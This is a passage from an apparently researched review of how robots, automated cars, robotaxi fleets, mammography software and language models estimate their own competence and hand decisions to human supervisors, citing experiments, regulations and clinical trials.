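The reports barely changed how much people said they trusted the robot. Ratings of its capability and reliability both rose slightly, but neither rise was statistically significant.

People's behaviour changed much more. The researchers measured it with a "control proportion", the robot's moves minus the person's moves, divided by the total. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the proportion is 0.5. People drove significantly more of the way themselves when the report said "bad" or "very bad" than when it said "good" or "very good". Israelsen and Ahmed, in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it’s going to be all right*, had already argued that designers should try to influence how people use a system rather than how much they say they trust it. They cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's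 performance raised people's stated trust, but their behaviour did not match it.

Participants also tended to follow the random reports. A robot that assesses itself badly could therefore lead its partner to take over unnecessarily, or to fail to intervene before the robot drives into a crater.

Even the informed reports may have been wrong for some robots. As Conlon and colleagues describe the method, the simulations used the good driving policy. If the robots that made half their moves at random also used those simulations, they were forecasting the performance of a much better driver.

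### Reassessing during the mission

Rerunning the whole assessment every second would keep the forecast current during a trip, but it takes too much computing. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* therefore proposed a test that takes little computing and shows when a new assessment is worthwhile. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, developed this into a working version of the model-quality factor and tried it on a real robot.

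The test uses the surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of every outcome less likely than the one the robot observed. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 4 metres along its path after ten seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 3.5 metres, the index is about 0.62, which gives little reason for concern. At 2 metres the index is about 0.05, and at 1 metre it is about 0.003. The robot calculates the index every second for each of its position coordinates and takes the lowest value as its model-quality score. If the score falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the trip again and sends the supervisor a new forecast.

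For a small wheeled robot in a laboratory, the score averaged 0.91 when the robot's model included the sandbags on its path, 0.60 when the model left them out, and 0.26 when a cardboard box unexpectedly blocked the way. The simulated robot's scores followed the same order, at 0.88, 0.16 and 0.08.

The check took about three thousandths of a second, while a full reassessment took 46 seconds on average. Each trip was limited to 60 seconds of driving, and in their main experiments the researchers did not count reassessment time toward that limit. A higher threshold triggered more reassessments, which took more computing but kept the forecast closer to the one the robot would have produced by reassessing at every step. The researchers treated that constantly updated forecast as the truth when they measured accuracy, so their accuracy results show how up to date the forecasts were, but they are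 little evidence of how often the robot was right about reaching its goal.

They also ran ten demonstrations with a human supervisor. Each time, a box appeared in front of the robot, the robot stopped, and its forecast fell to "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control. The robot then reassessed its chances, reported "very good confidence", and finished the trip. The demonstrations show that the equipment worked, but because the supervisor was Conlon, the paper's first author, they leave open how well an ordinary operator would use the updates.

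### Checking assumptions instead

Another approach is assumption-alignment tracking, in which designers list the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making programs and write a check for each one (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023, *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*). For a robot that arranges coloured blocks, the designers might assume that its camera can tell red from orange and that a block stays where the gripper put it. Other checks estimate how much of the task is complete.

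The robot runs the checks as it works and compares the pattern of results with patterns from past runs. Suppose it would normally need 60 seconds to arrange its blocks, but two blocks have slipped. It finds three past runs with similar slips that took 20, 30 and 40 seconds longer than expected. It adds the average, 30 seconds, and predicts 90 seconds. If the standard is 80 seconds, the robot reports that it will probably miss the standard.

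Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks and on a real robot that put blocks of different shapes and colours in order. They report accurate predictions, including when they changed the environment or the robot's hardware partway through a trial.

The main practical difference from FaMSeC is that a FaMSeC robot forecasts by simulating the future with its model, whereas this robot forecasts from what happened when similar assumptions failed before. The second method could help Unit 7, the lunch-delivery robot with the worn wheel, if its simulator assumed a healthy wheel. A check on whether the robot travels in a straight line would fail, and past trips with the same fault would show how late it was likely to be.

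Someone has to write all those checks, however. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated robot depends on a huge number of assumptions, and that designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. A broken assumption doesn't always mean failure either, since the doughnut truck may get through if the gang's motorcycles break down. Cao and colleagues accept that writing the checks takes effort that could have gone into making a better robot. They complain, though, that nobody has a systematic way to assess all of FaMSeC's factors and combine them. They suggest combining the two methods by using self-confidence scores as some of their progress checks.

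### A confident forecast from a wrong model

The most serious objection to FaMSeC is that the robot judges itself using its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Suppose the truck's model assumes that the gang wanders at random, but the gang actually always waits at the only bridge. The truck simulates its delivery and arrives in nine runs out of ten, with the same points as before. Its surplus is 540 and its shortfall is 120, so its score is 0.64, which is "good" on the scale from the 2022 experiment. On the real roads, it arrives only half the time. The surplus should be 300 and the shortfall 600, which gives a score of −0.33, or "bad". The only error is in how the truck models the gang's behaviour, but it leads the supervisor to approve a delivery that they should probably have cancelled.

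Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. They reply that a supervisor should trust a good outcome score only if solver quality and model quality are also good. If the truck's model fits the records of its past trips badly, for example, a low model-quality score would give the supervisor a reason to doubt the 0.64.

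This is a reasonable reply for a truck that has already made many deliveries on the same roads. On its first trip in a new town, the truck has no records to compare with the model. The surprise index can still help during the trip, but only once the truck reaches the part of the world that its model gets wrong. Its position may match the model's predictions at every step until it is ambushed at the bridge.

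Detecting a bad model is also easier than repairing it. In the experiments on reassessment, printed markers on the box helped the robot's camera recognise it, so the robot could add the box to its model before simulating again. A robot that slows down on ground it can't identify will detect that it is moving more slowly than predicted, but its new forecast will still assume normal ground ahead. It would do better to tell the supervisor that its forecast is unreliable than to send another confident one.

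Checks on position don't help if the robot's estimate of its position is wrong. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that FaMSeC mostly assumes the robot's cameras and other sensors are working properly. They also concede that a robot can at best detect the problems its designers built it to look for, and the same limit applies to a list of assumptions. They therefore want engineers to compare forecasts with outcomes, for example by using the Brier score on predicted chances of success. That comparison would show that the truck was overconfident about the bridge, but only after enough deliveries, some of which would fail.

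### What came of the DARPA programme

DARPA's programme asked its research teams for measures of this kind. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the teams had to show whether a system's self-assessment covered every factor that affected its competence, got each factor's effect right and predicted performance accurately. They also had to show whether the system then kept to the level it had stated.

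Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported that the programme would include demonstrations on military platforms. In work for the programme, the engineering company Draper and the Colorado group applied FaMSeC to a simulated mission in which a drone had to collect data from a radio tower without an adversary detecting it. The drone learned a model of its world and used it to forecast its own performance before the mission, accounting for factors such as battery life and the environment.

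Another project dealt with the sensors that FaMSeC takes for granted. UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* announced research on how robots could model the competence of their own perception software. DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete.

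## Automated cars that must detect when to hand over

The doughnut truck forecasts its chances because its designers chose to build that in, but some cars are required by law to track their limits. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving a car with an automated lane keeping system, which steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods while the driver does something else, such as watching a film on the dashboard screen. The driver must be ready to take over when the car signals.

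The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). It originally capped the speed at 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between traffic moving in opposite directions, which in practice means motorways and similar roads.

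### What the car must detect

The system has to recognise "all situations" that require it to hand control back to the driver. Some occur at a known point, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. Others are likely but happen at an unknown time, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. A fault in the car also counts if it stops the system from meeting the regulation.

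The car continuously checks itself for faults, and these checks cover the range of its sensors. Suppose the manufacturer has declared that the front sensors detect objects 200 metres away. After starting, the car might confirm this by detecting an object at least that far away. If mud on a sensor hides everything beyond 90 metres, the car can't confirm this range and the driver can't switch the system on. The car must also lower its top speed when rain or fog shortens the sensors' range. In Nelson and Narens's terms, checking the range is monitoring and lowering the top speed is control.

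The car only has to detect whether it can carry on, whereas the robots that reported "good confidence" had to state how likely they were to succeed. An engineer would therefore count how often the car misses a limit or raises a needless alarm, instead of measuring calibration. "All situations" also covers only the types of situation that the manufacturer declares in advance will trigger a request. A car can pass every self-check and still meet a situation that isn't on the list, the same weakness that the robotics researchers conceded.

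The car must also estimate the state of its human partner. It has to ask the driver to take over if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds without a suitable reaction it has to start a hand-over.

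Under these limits, if a driver loses consciousness just after the car registers both signs, up to 30 seconds can pass before the warning and another 15 before the hand-over request. The car then normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h it would cover about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. A camera that detects closed eyes could shorten the delay considerably, and the regulation lets the car judge a driver unavailable at any time.

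### From the request to a standstill

The regulation calls the request a "transition demand". It starts with a light and either a sound or a vibration, and the car shuts off any film or game on its own screens. Within 4 seconds of the start of the demand, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop by itself, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started.

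The car has to keep driving safely throughout those ten seconds. When it stops, it should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the distance from the request to a standstill is

$$36.1 \times 10 + \frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 361 + 163 = 524 \text{ metres}$$

When an exit is known in advance, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before reaching the exit. One column of the table shows the tightest case under these assumptions, with a driver who never responds. The other shows what happens when a single sensor fails without warning.

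| Time | Planned exit | Sudden sensor fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The map shows the exit ahead | The system works normally |
| 0 s | 524 m before the exit, the request starts | The self-check detects the fault and the request starts at once |
| By 4 s | The warning gets stronger and the driver can feel it | The same |
| 10 s | 163 m before the exit, the hazard lights come on and the car begins to brake | The hazard lights come on and the car begins to brake |
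| 19 s | The car stands still just before the exit | The car stands still 524 m beyond the point where it detected the fault |

The manufacturer can easily give the driver more time before the planned exit by starting the request two kilometres ahead. The car can't start the request any earlier for the fault, so it must either have enough working sensors to drive another 361 metres at full speed or slow down while it waits for the driver. The clause sets ten seconds as a minimum and gives no maximum.

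A single failed sensor isn't normally a "severe" failure under the regulation. If a more essential part fails, such as an electronic control unit, the car may begin to stop immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre by itself, with full braking if necessary. For example, at 130 km/h a car would reach a stationary lorry that comes into view 100 metres ahead in 2.8 seconds, so a request to take over would be of little use to someone watching a film.

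Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The hazard lights stay on, the car must not move without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again. *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that European, German, Swiss and US requirements lack detailed rules for returning the car to normal driving or getting it to a garage after such a stop.

### How quickly people take over

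Researchers usually study take-overs by letting a car or simulator drive, interrupting the participant with a request to take control, and timing the response. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies and analysed the average take-over time under each set of conditions to find out what made people faster or slower.

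People took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the request included a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. They were slower when holding a device such as a phone or doing something else that required looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect. A separate paper, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covered 51 studies and estimated that take-over alerts shortened take-over time by 64.7%, while displays projected into the driver's line of sight shortened it by 14.8%.

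This evidence supports requiring more than a warning light, as the regulation does. It also shows a gap, because the car can stop a film on its own dashboard screen but not on the driver's phone.

Ten seconds may not be enough for every driver, even though average take-over times in experiments are typically a few seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages they analysed. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* also reports that take-over times were more spread out in conditions with a longer average.

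A made-up example shows why the spread matters. Suppose take-over times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, and follow a log-normal distribution, with a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 90 would need more than ten seconds. If holding a phone doubled both figures, that would rise to about one in eight. The car could still stop safely for most of these drivers, but it would stop on a motorway much more often.

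Drivers may also respond faster in the experiments than they would on the road. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded faster if they had already taken over from the car in the same experiment. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for eight months won't have had that recent practice when a sensor first fails.

Takeover speed is a poor measure of success. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane records a better time than one who spends six seconds checking the mirrors first. Martens and Zhang note that their analysis covered how long people took to take over, not how well they drove afterwards. Drivers with more time available generally took longer to take over but performed better.

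Regulation No. 157 partly guards against this. When a driver takes the wheel in response to a request, the car must confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches the system off. Looking at the road or the mirrors is enough to pass this check. But in Endsley's definition of situation awareness, perception is only the first step, and a driver can look at the road without understanding that the lane is about to end.

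The answer to the committee's question about hand-offs depends heavily on how much time the driver has. Detecting a limit helps the driver if the car detects it early or can keep driving safely until the driver is ready. If the car detects the limit only three seconds before a crash, even a perfectly accurate detection is mainly useful for automatic braking.

### The rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The same requirements appear in UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals, and in a Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the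 rules to take effect in January 2027.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

The new rules cover automated driving systems whether or not they rely on a person to take over. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software company AUTOCRYPT, a system that relies on a person must verify that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. In April 2026, the engineering organisation SAE proposed guidance, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, to clarify that both types must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving the conditions they can handle.

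How manufacturers must prove safety has changed more than the basic duty. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), regulators will rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on how the manufacturer manages safety, how it monitors its cars in use, and a "safety case". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

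This lets a regulator consider situations that a track test would miss, but it leaves more to the manufacturer's judgement. For a meeting in October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with a European road-safety group, proposed firmer wording on hand-overs. Warnings would have to become stronger if the person isn't re-engaging, and the car would have to head for a safe stop when there is too little time for a hand-over. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists both as requests to change the new regulations. Regulation No. 157 already requires stronger warnings after four seconds.

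China has its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. It also requires the car to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the person does not take over, according to a separate GlobalAutoRegs entry.

### Taxis that ask remote staff

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to hand over to. When a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is unsure what to do, it can contact staff elsewhere. One group can support many cars because, at any given moment, most don't need help.

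On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos on social media showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo published its own explanation a few days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. A car may still occasionally ask a person to confirm that it has made the safest choice. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, and the company described "a concentrated spike" in these requests. The requests backed up, and in some cases the slow replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

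The account openly explains the cause but omits the number of requests, the number of staff and how long cars waited. It also doesn't show that every car in the videos was waiting for a reply. If cars had sent requests at one in ten of the 7,000 dark lights, there would have been about 700 requests. At one in a hundred, there would have been about 70. Either number could be manageable over a whole day but far too many in half an hour.

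Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised to improve its emergency procedures. Waymo said the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and had worked during smaller power cuts. A rule for when cars should ask for confirmation can work for a small fleet but fail for a much larger one.

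### When every car asks at once

Waymo's difficulty can arise even if each car judges its own uncertainty well. Suppose ten staff look after 500 taxis and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so the staff can handle 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening the cars send an average of five a minute, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked van or a confusing set of cones. If the requests are independent, the number per minute follows a Poisson distribution and would exceed 20 about once in 23 years.

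The assumption of independence fails during a power cut, because hundreds of cars encounter the same problem within minutes. If requests rise to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give. Some of those cars will be blocking junctions, which slows other traffic and possibly the emergency services.

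Hiring more staff would help, but most of them would be idle outside the worst hour of the year. Since the cars all face the same problem, it makes more sense to solve it once for the whole fleet. An employee or a feed from the power company could alert the fleet that the traffic lights are out in a district, and every car there could apply the four-way-stop rule without requesting help. Waymo's update seems to work similarly.

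Making cars ask less often could let through mistakes that staff would have caught, though. If staff almost always approved the car's plan, the checks wasted time and Waymo loses little by dropping them, but the risk is greater if staff changed the plan at, say, one junction in twenty. Waymo's account doesn't give the proportion of plans that staff changed, so an outsider can't tell whether the more decisive cars are also safer.

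A car could also take into account the length of the queue for help. A question worth asking when the reply takes ten seconds may not be if the reply takes five minutes and the car is standing in a junction. If staff are busy, the car might do better to park in a side street before it asks. To decide this, it needs to estimate how busy its helpers are as well as its own limits, much as a lane-keeping car has to monitor whether its driver is available.

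International rules on remote support are still being developed. For the October 2026 meeting, the UK suggested first agreeing on definitions for the different kinds of remote support. It then raised the possibility of new requirements for what a vehicle must do "when expected remote support is not provided", in the words of the summary on GlobalAutoRegs.

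## Breast-screening software that leaves uncertain scans to radiologists

A radiologist has far more time to take over a case than a driver has to take over a car. If screening software can't confidently classify a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), the scan can wait until a radiologist reads it. Most cases are also easy. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women.

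In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed adding software to this process through "decision referral". The software gives each scan a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious) and compares the score with two thresholds.

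Suppose the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9. A scan that scores 0.03 gets a "normal" label, while one that scores 0.4 goes to the radiologist without a label. A scan that scores 0.97 also has no label at first, but if the radiologist judges it normal, a warning marks the suspicious area. The radiologist can accept or reject this warning, which is called the safety net. Because the warning is delayed, radiologists form their own opinion before they see the software's.

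### Setting the two thresholds

Several of the researchers worked for Vara, the German company that makes the software. The team tried many pairs of thresholds on old scans with known outcomes. For example, they might set the lower threshold so that 97% of the cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of the healthy scans scored below it. For each pair, they calculated what would have happened if the software had decided the cases it was confident about and the radiologist's original decision had stood for the rest. They then tested the pairs on scans from two other screening sites.

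The table applies the results from those two sites to 100,000 women, 600 of whom have a cancer that screening can detect.

| Cancers above lower threshold | Healthy scans below upper threshold | Cancers found | False alarms | Healthy scans labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, no software | | 523 | 6,560 | |
| 97% | 98% | 539 | 5,670 | 62,600 |
| 99% | 98% | 546 | 6,660 | 44,200 |
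| 95% | 98% | 530 | 4,770 | 73,400 |
| 97% | 95% | 553 | 7,850 | 62,600 |
| 97% | 99% | 530 | 4,970 | 62,600 |

Leibig and colleagues used the 97% and 98% thresholds for their main results. Moving the lower threshold down, so that 99% of cancers score above it, finds seven more cancers, but radiologists then have to read 18,400 more healthy scans that would otherwise have been labelled "normal". Moving the upper threshold down, so that only 95% of healthy scans score below it, finds 14 more cancers but also causes about 2,200 more false alarms.

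When the software decided every case, it did worse than the average radiologist. It found 84.6% of the cancers and cleared 91.3% of the healthy women, while the radiologist found 87.2% and cleared 93.4%. The software improved the results only when it left the uncertain scans to radiologists.

These figures come from a simulation in which the radiologist accepts every label and warning. The original screening had found every cancer in the data, so the simulation can't show whether the software would catch tumours that both radiologists missed.

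### What happened in German clinics

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of Vara's software in everyday use. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software labelled 56.7% of the scans normal.

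For each scan, each of the two radiologists chose between Vara's viewing program and their usual one, so the assignment of scans to the software was not random. A scan counted as read with the software if at least one of the two used Vara's program.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Scans labelled normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
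| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Radiologists with the software found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) without recalling more women. The recall finding depends on the adjustment, because the software group had more recalls in the raw figures.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the labels in their work list before choosing a program. Some read all the "normal" scans in Vara's program and then switched to their usual one for the rest, partly because Vara's program at first lacked a way to zoom in on all four images at once. The software group therefore received more than its share of easy scans. The researchers learned of this during the study and reweighted the scans so that the two groups matched on which radiologists read them and on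 whether the software had labelled them normal.

Reweighting can't balance differences that it leaves out. "Not labelled normal" covers both a slightly unclear scan and an obvious tumour, and radiologists may have divided these unevenly between the two programs. As a check, the researchers ran their method on a placebo with no real effect and found a difference of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. Bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase in detection, but it could explain a good part of it.

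The individual warnings are easier to interpret. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and accepted 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the study. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 software-group scans labeled "normal".

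Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives. About 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous, and treating them does harm for no benefit. A better test is whether fewer women develop interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Eisemann and colleagues were still waiting for follow-up data on these when they published. The data would also show how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right.

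Radiologists in PRAIM still read the scans labelled normal, but they spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for unlabelled scans. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the scans labelled normal, reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software.

### Randomised evidence and later trials

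The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with or without software. The software's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary screening. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the software reduced reading work by 44%.

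MASAI is much stronger evidence than PRAIM that such software can help, but less direct evidence for decision referral. Every scan in MASAI had at least one human reader, and the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the higher sensitivity may have come from the marks rather than the triage.

A Spanish study of 31,301 women, described in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, went further and left low-risk scans unread by radiologists. It compared this approach with ordinary double reading on the same women. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%. The extra recalls came from two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, recalls and detection stayed about the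 same.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, British researchers modelled different settings for a system that, as in MASAI, sends some scans to only one radiologist. One setting saved 44% of the reading work but missed one cancer that routine screening had found. Another saved 37% and missed none. A difference of one cancer is too small to show which setting is safer, which is one reason to run very large trials. England has started one that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

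### Learning when the clinician is more likely to be right

Software can also use past cases to learn when to defer. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a system called CoDoC that works alongside an existing diagnostic program without changing it. Engineers train CoDoC on the program's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past patient. CoDoC uses these to estimate the scores at which the clinician does better than the program.

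Let *z* be the score, and let *a(z)* be 1 if the program calls that score diseased and 0 if it calls it healthy. Among past patients with that score, the clinician caught a share *s(z)* of the diseased ones and cleared a share *t(z)* of the healthy ones. The densities *f*₁(*z*) and *f*₀(*z*) describe how common the score is among diseased and healthy patients. If λ is the weight on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity, the advantage of deferring is

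$$A(z) = \lambda f_1(z)\,[s(z)-a(z)] + (1-\lambda) f_0(z)\,[t(z)-(1-a(z))]$$

CoDoC defers to the clinician when this is positive. For a score that the program classifies as healthy, deferring catches the cancers that the clinician would find but adds the false alarms that the clinician would raise.

Suppose 1,000 past scans have a score near 0.3, which the program classifies as healthy, and 50 of them turned out to be cancer. Two clinics each count a missed cancer as 10 points lost and a false alarm as 1 point lost. If the first clinic's radiologists caught 40 of the 50 cancers and raised 60 false alarms, deferring to them gains 400 points and loses 60, so CoDoC should defer. If the second clinic's radiologists caught only 10 and raised 150 false alarms, deferring gains 100 points and loses 150, so the program should keep these scans. The program's scores and error rate are the same in both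 clinics, so the right choice differs only because the radiologists make different mistakes.

This is the rule that Nalisnick and colleagues state for a single case, with different weights for different errors. Vara's thresholds also reflect radiologists' errors, because Leibig and colleagues tested each pair of thresholds against radiologists' past decisions. Dvijotham and colleagues found that this kind of threshold search worked about as well as CoDoC when they had plenty of past cases. With few cases, CoDoC did better because it smooths out chance variation between neighbouring scores.

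On past British mammograms, CoDoC combined with double reading would have cut recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women while finding as many cancers. It would have needed 0.7 human readings per scan instead of 2.1.

Dvijotham and colleagues paired CoDoC with five commercial programs that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It improved three of them but not the two most accurate. Even when the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves, it barely improved those two. A program may estimate its own reliability well, but handing over cases doesn't help unless its human partner is more accurate than the program at some range of its scores.

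Learned deferral can also use the program's uncertainty. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) applies this to a program that detects fluid around the lungs. The program deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for a method without that information, and was just as accurate overall.

Like the 2022 simulation of Vara's software, the CoDoC tests used old records. Google DeepMind (2023), which employed some of the researchers, described the setting as "hypothetical". Clinicians might read scans differently if they knew the software had passed them only the difficult ones.

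### Whether a fixed score counts as self-awareness

Vara's score describes the breast, but a record of past results lets anyone convert it into an estimate of the software's reliability on that case. A score of 0.03, for example, means that the scan looks healthy. If only 1% of scans with that score turn out to be cancer, the software is right 99% of the time when it calls them normal.

The National Academies committee wanted systems that attach accurate confidence estimates to their outputs or alert a person to step in. Decision referral does a basic version of both, so it meets the committee's definition for single cases. But the committee also described a system having a model of its own performance, and this software only has thresholds that engineers chose and stored after measuring its errors. If its error rate doubled the next day, it would go on labelling scans as before. Lewis and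 colleagues require a self-aware system to be able to update what it knows, so a fixed score with fixed thresholds doesn't count as self-awareness under their condition.

This difference matters in practice when something changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that ran at two London screening services in 2023 without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set its thresholds using scans from 2016. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers noticed the gap and raised the thresholds, which lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

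The system still separated cancers from healthy scans about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods, but the old threshold was now wrong. New equipment can cause such a shift. In the older scans that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer.

### Finding out that the thresholds no longer fit

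In London, the scores rose, which is easier to notice than a drop because too many recalls show up within days. Suppose instead that a new scanner lowers every score by 0.05 and the lower threshold is 0.10. A cancer that would have scored 0.12 now scores 0.07 and gets a "normal" label. The clinic sees fewer suspicious scans and has less work, which may look like an improvement.

Counting mistakes would be a slow way to discover this. At the rate in PRAIM, a clinic that labels 12,000 scans normal each year would expect its radiologists to find one or two cancers among them. If a fault tripled that number, they would find four or five, and it could take most of a year to be sure the increase wasn't chance. If nobody read the "normal" scans, those cancers would be found only when a woman noticed a lump or returned for her next screening.

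The share of scans labelled normal gives a much faster signal. If a clinic screens 400 women a week and the software usually labels 60% of scans normal, it should label about 240 normal each week, give or take 10 or so. A week with 200 or 280 would be a good reason to investigate. In PRAIM, Vara monitored the software's predictions live. The software could easily run the weekly check itself, and it would then be tracking its own behaviour over time.

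Letting the software reset its thresholds automatically so that it always labelled 60% of scans normal would be riskier, because the women being screened may have changed rather than the scanner. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women at a first screening and 6.2 at later ones. A clinic that suddenly sees many first-time attenders should therefore probably get fewer "normal" labels. Software that restored the usual share would be giving that label to scans that were previously too suspicious to receive it.

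A clinic can retune the thresholds properly if it has local scans with known outcomes. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved a diagnostic program to an American clinic with a different population, its accuracy fell. After they retrained only CoDoC's deferral rule on local cases, CoDoC outperformed both the program and the clinic's radiologists. But a clinic with a new scanner has no such cases on the first day, so its radiologists would need to keep reading every scan until it has them.

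## Language models that estimate whether they know an answer

A clinic can tune breast-screening software with past results because the software does one narrow job. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions on almost any subject, and for most subjects nobody has a record of how often it is right. A person who works with one therefore depends much more on the model's own estimate of whether it knows the answer.

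### The probability of knowing

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model could estimate, before answering a question, the probability that it knew the answer. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know".

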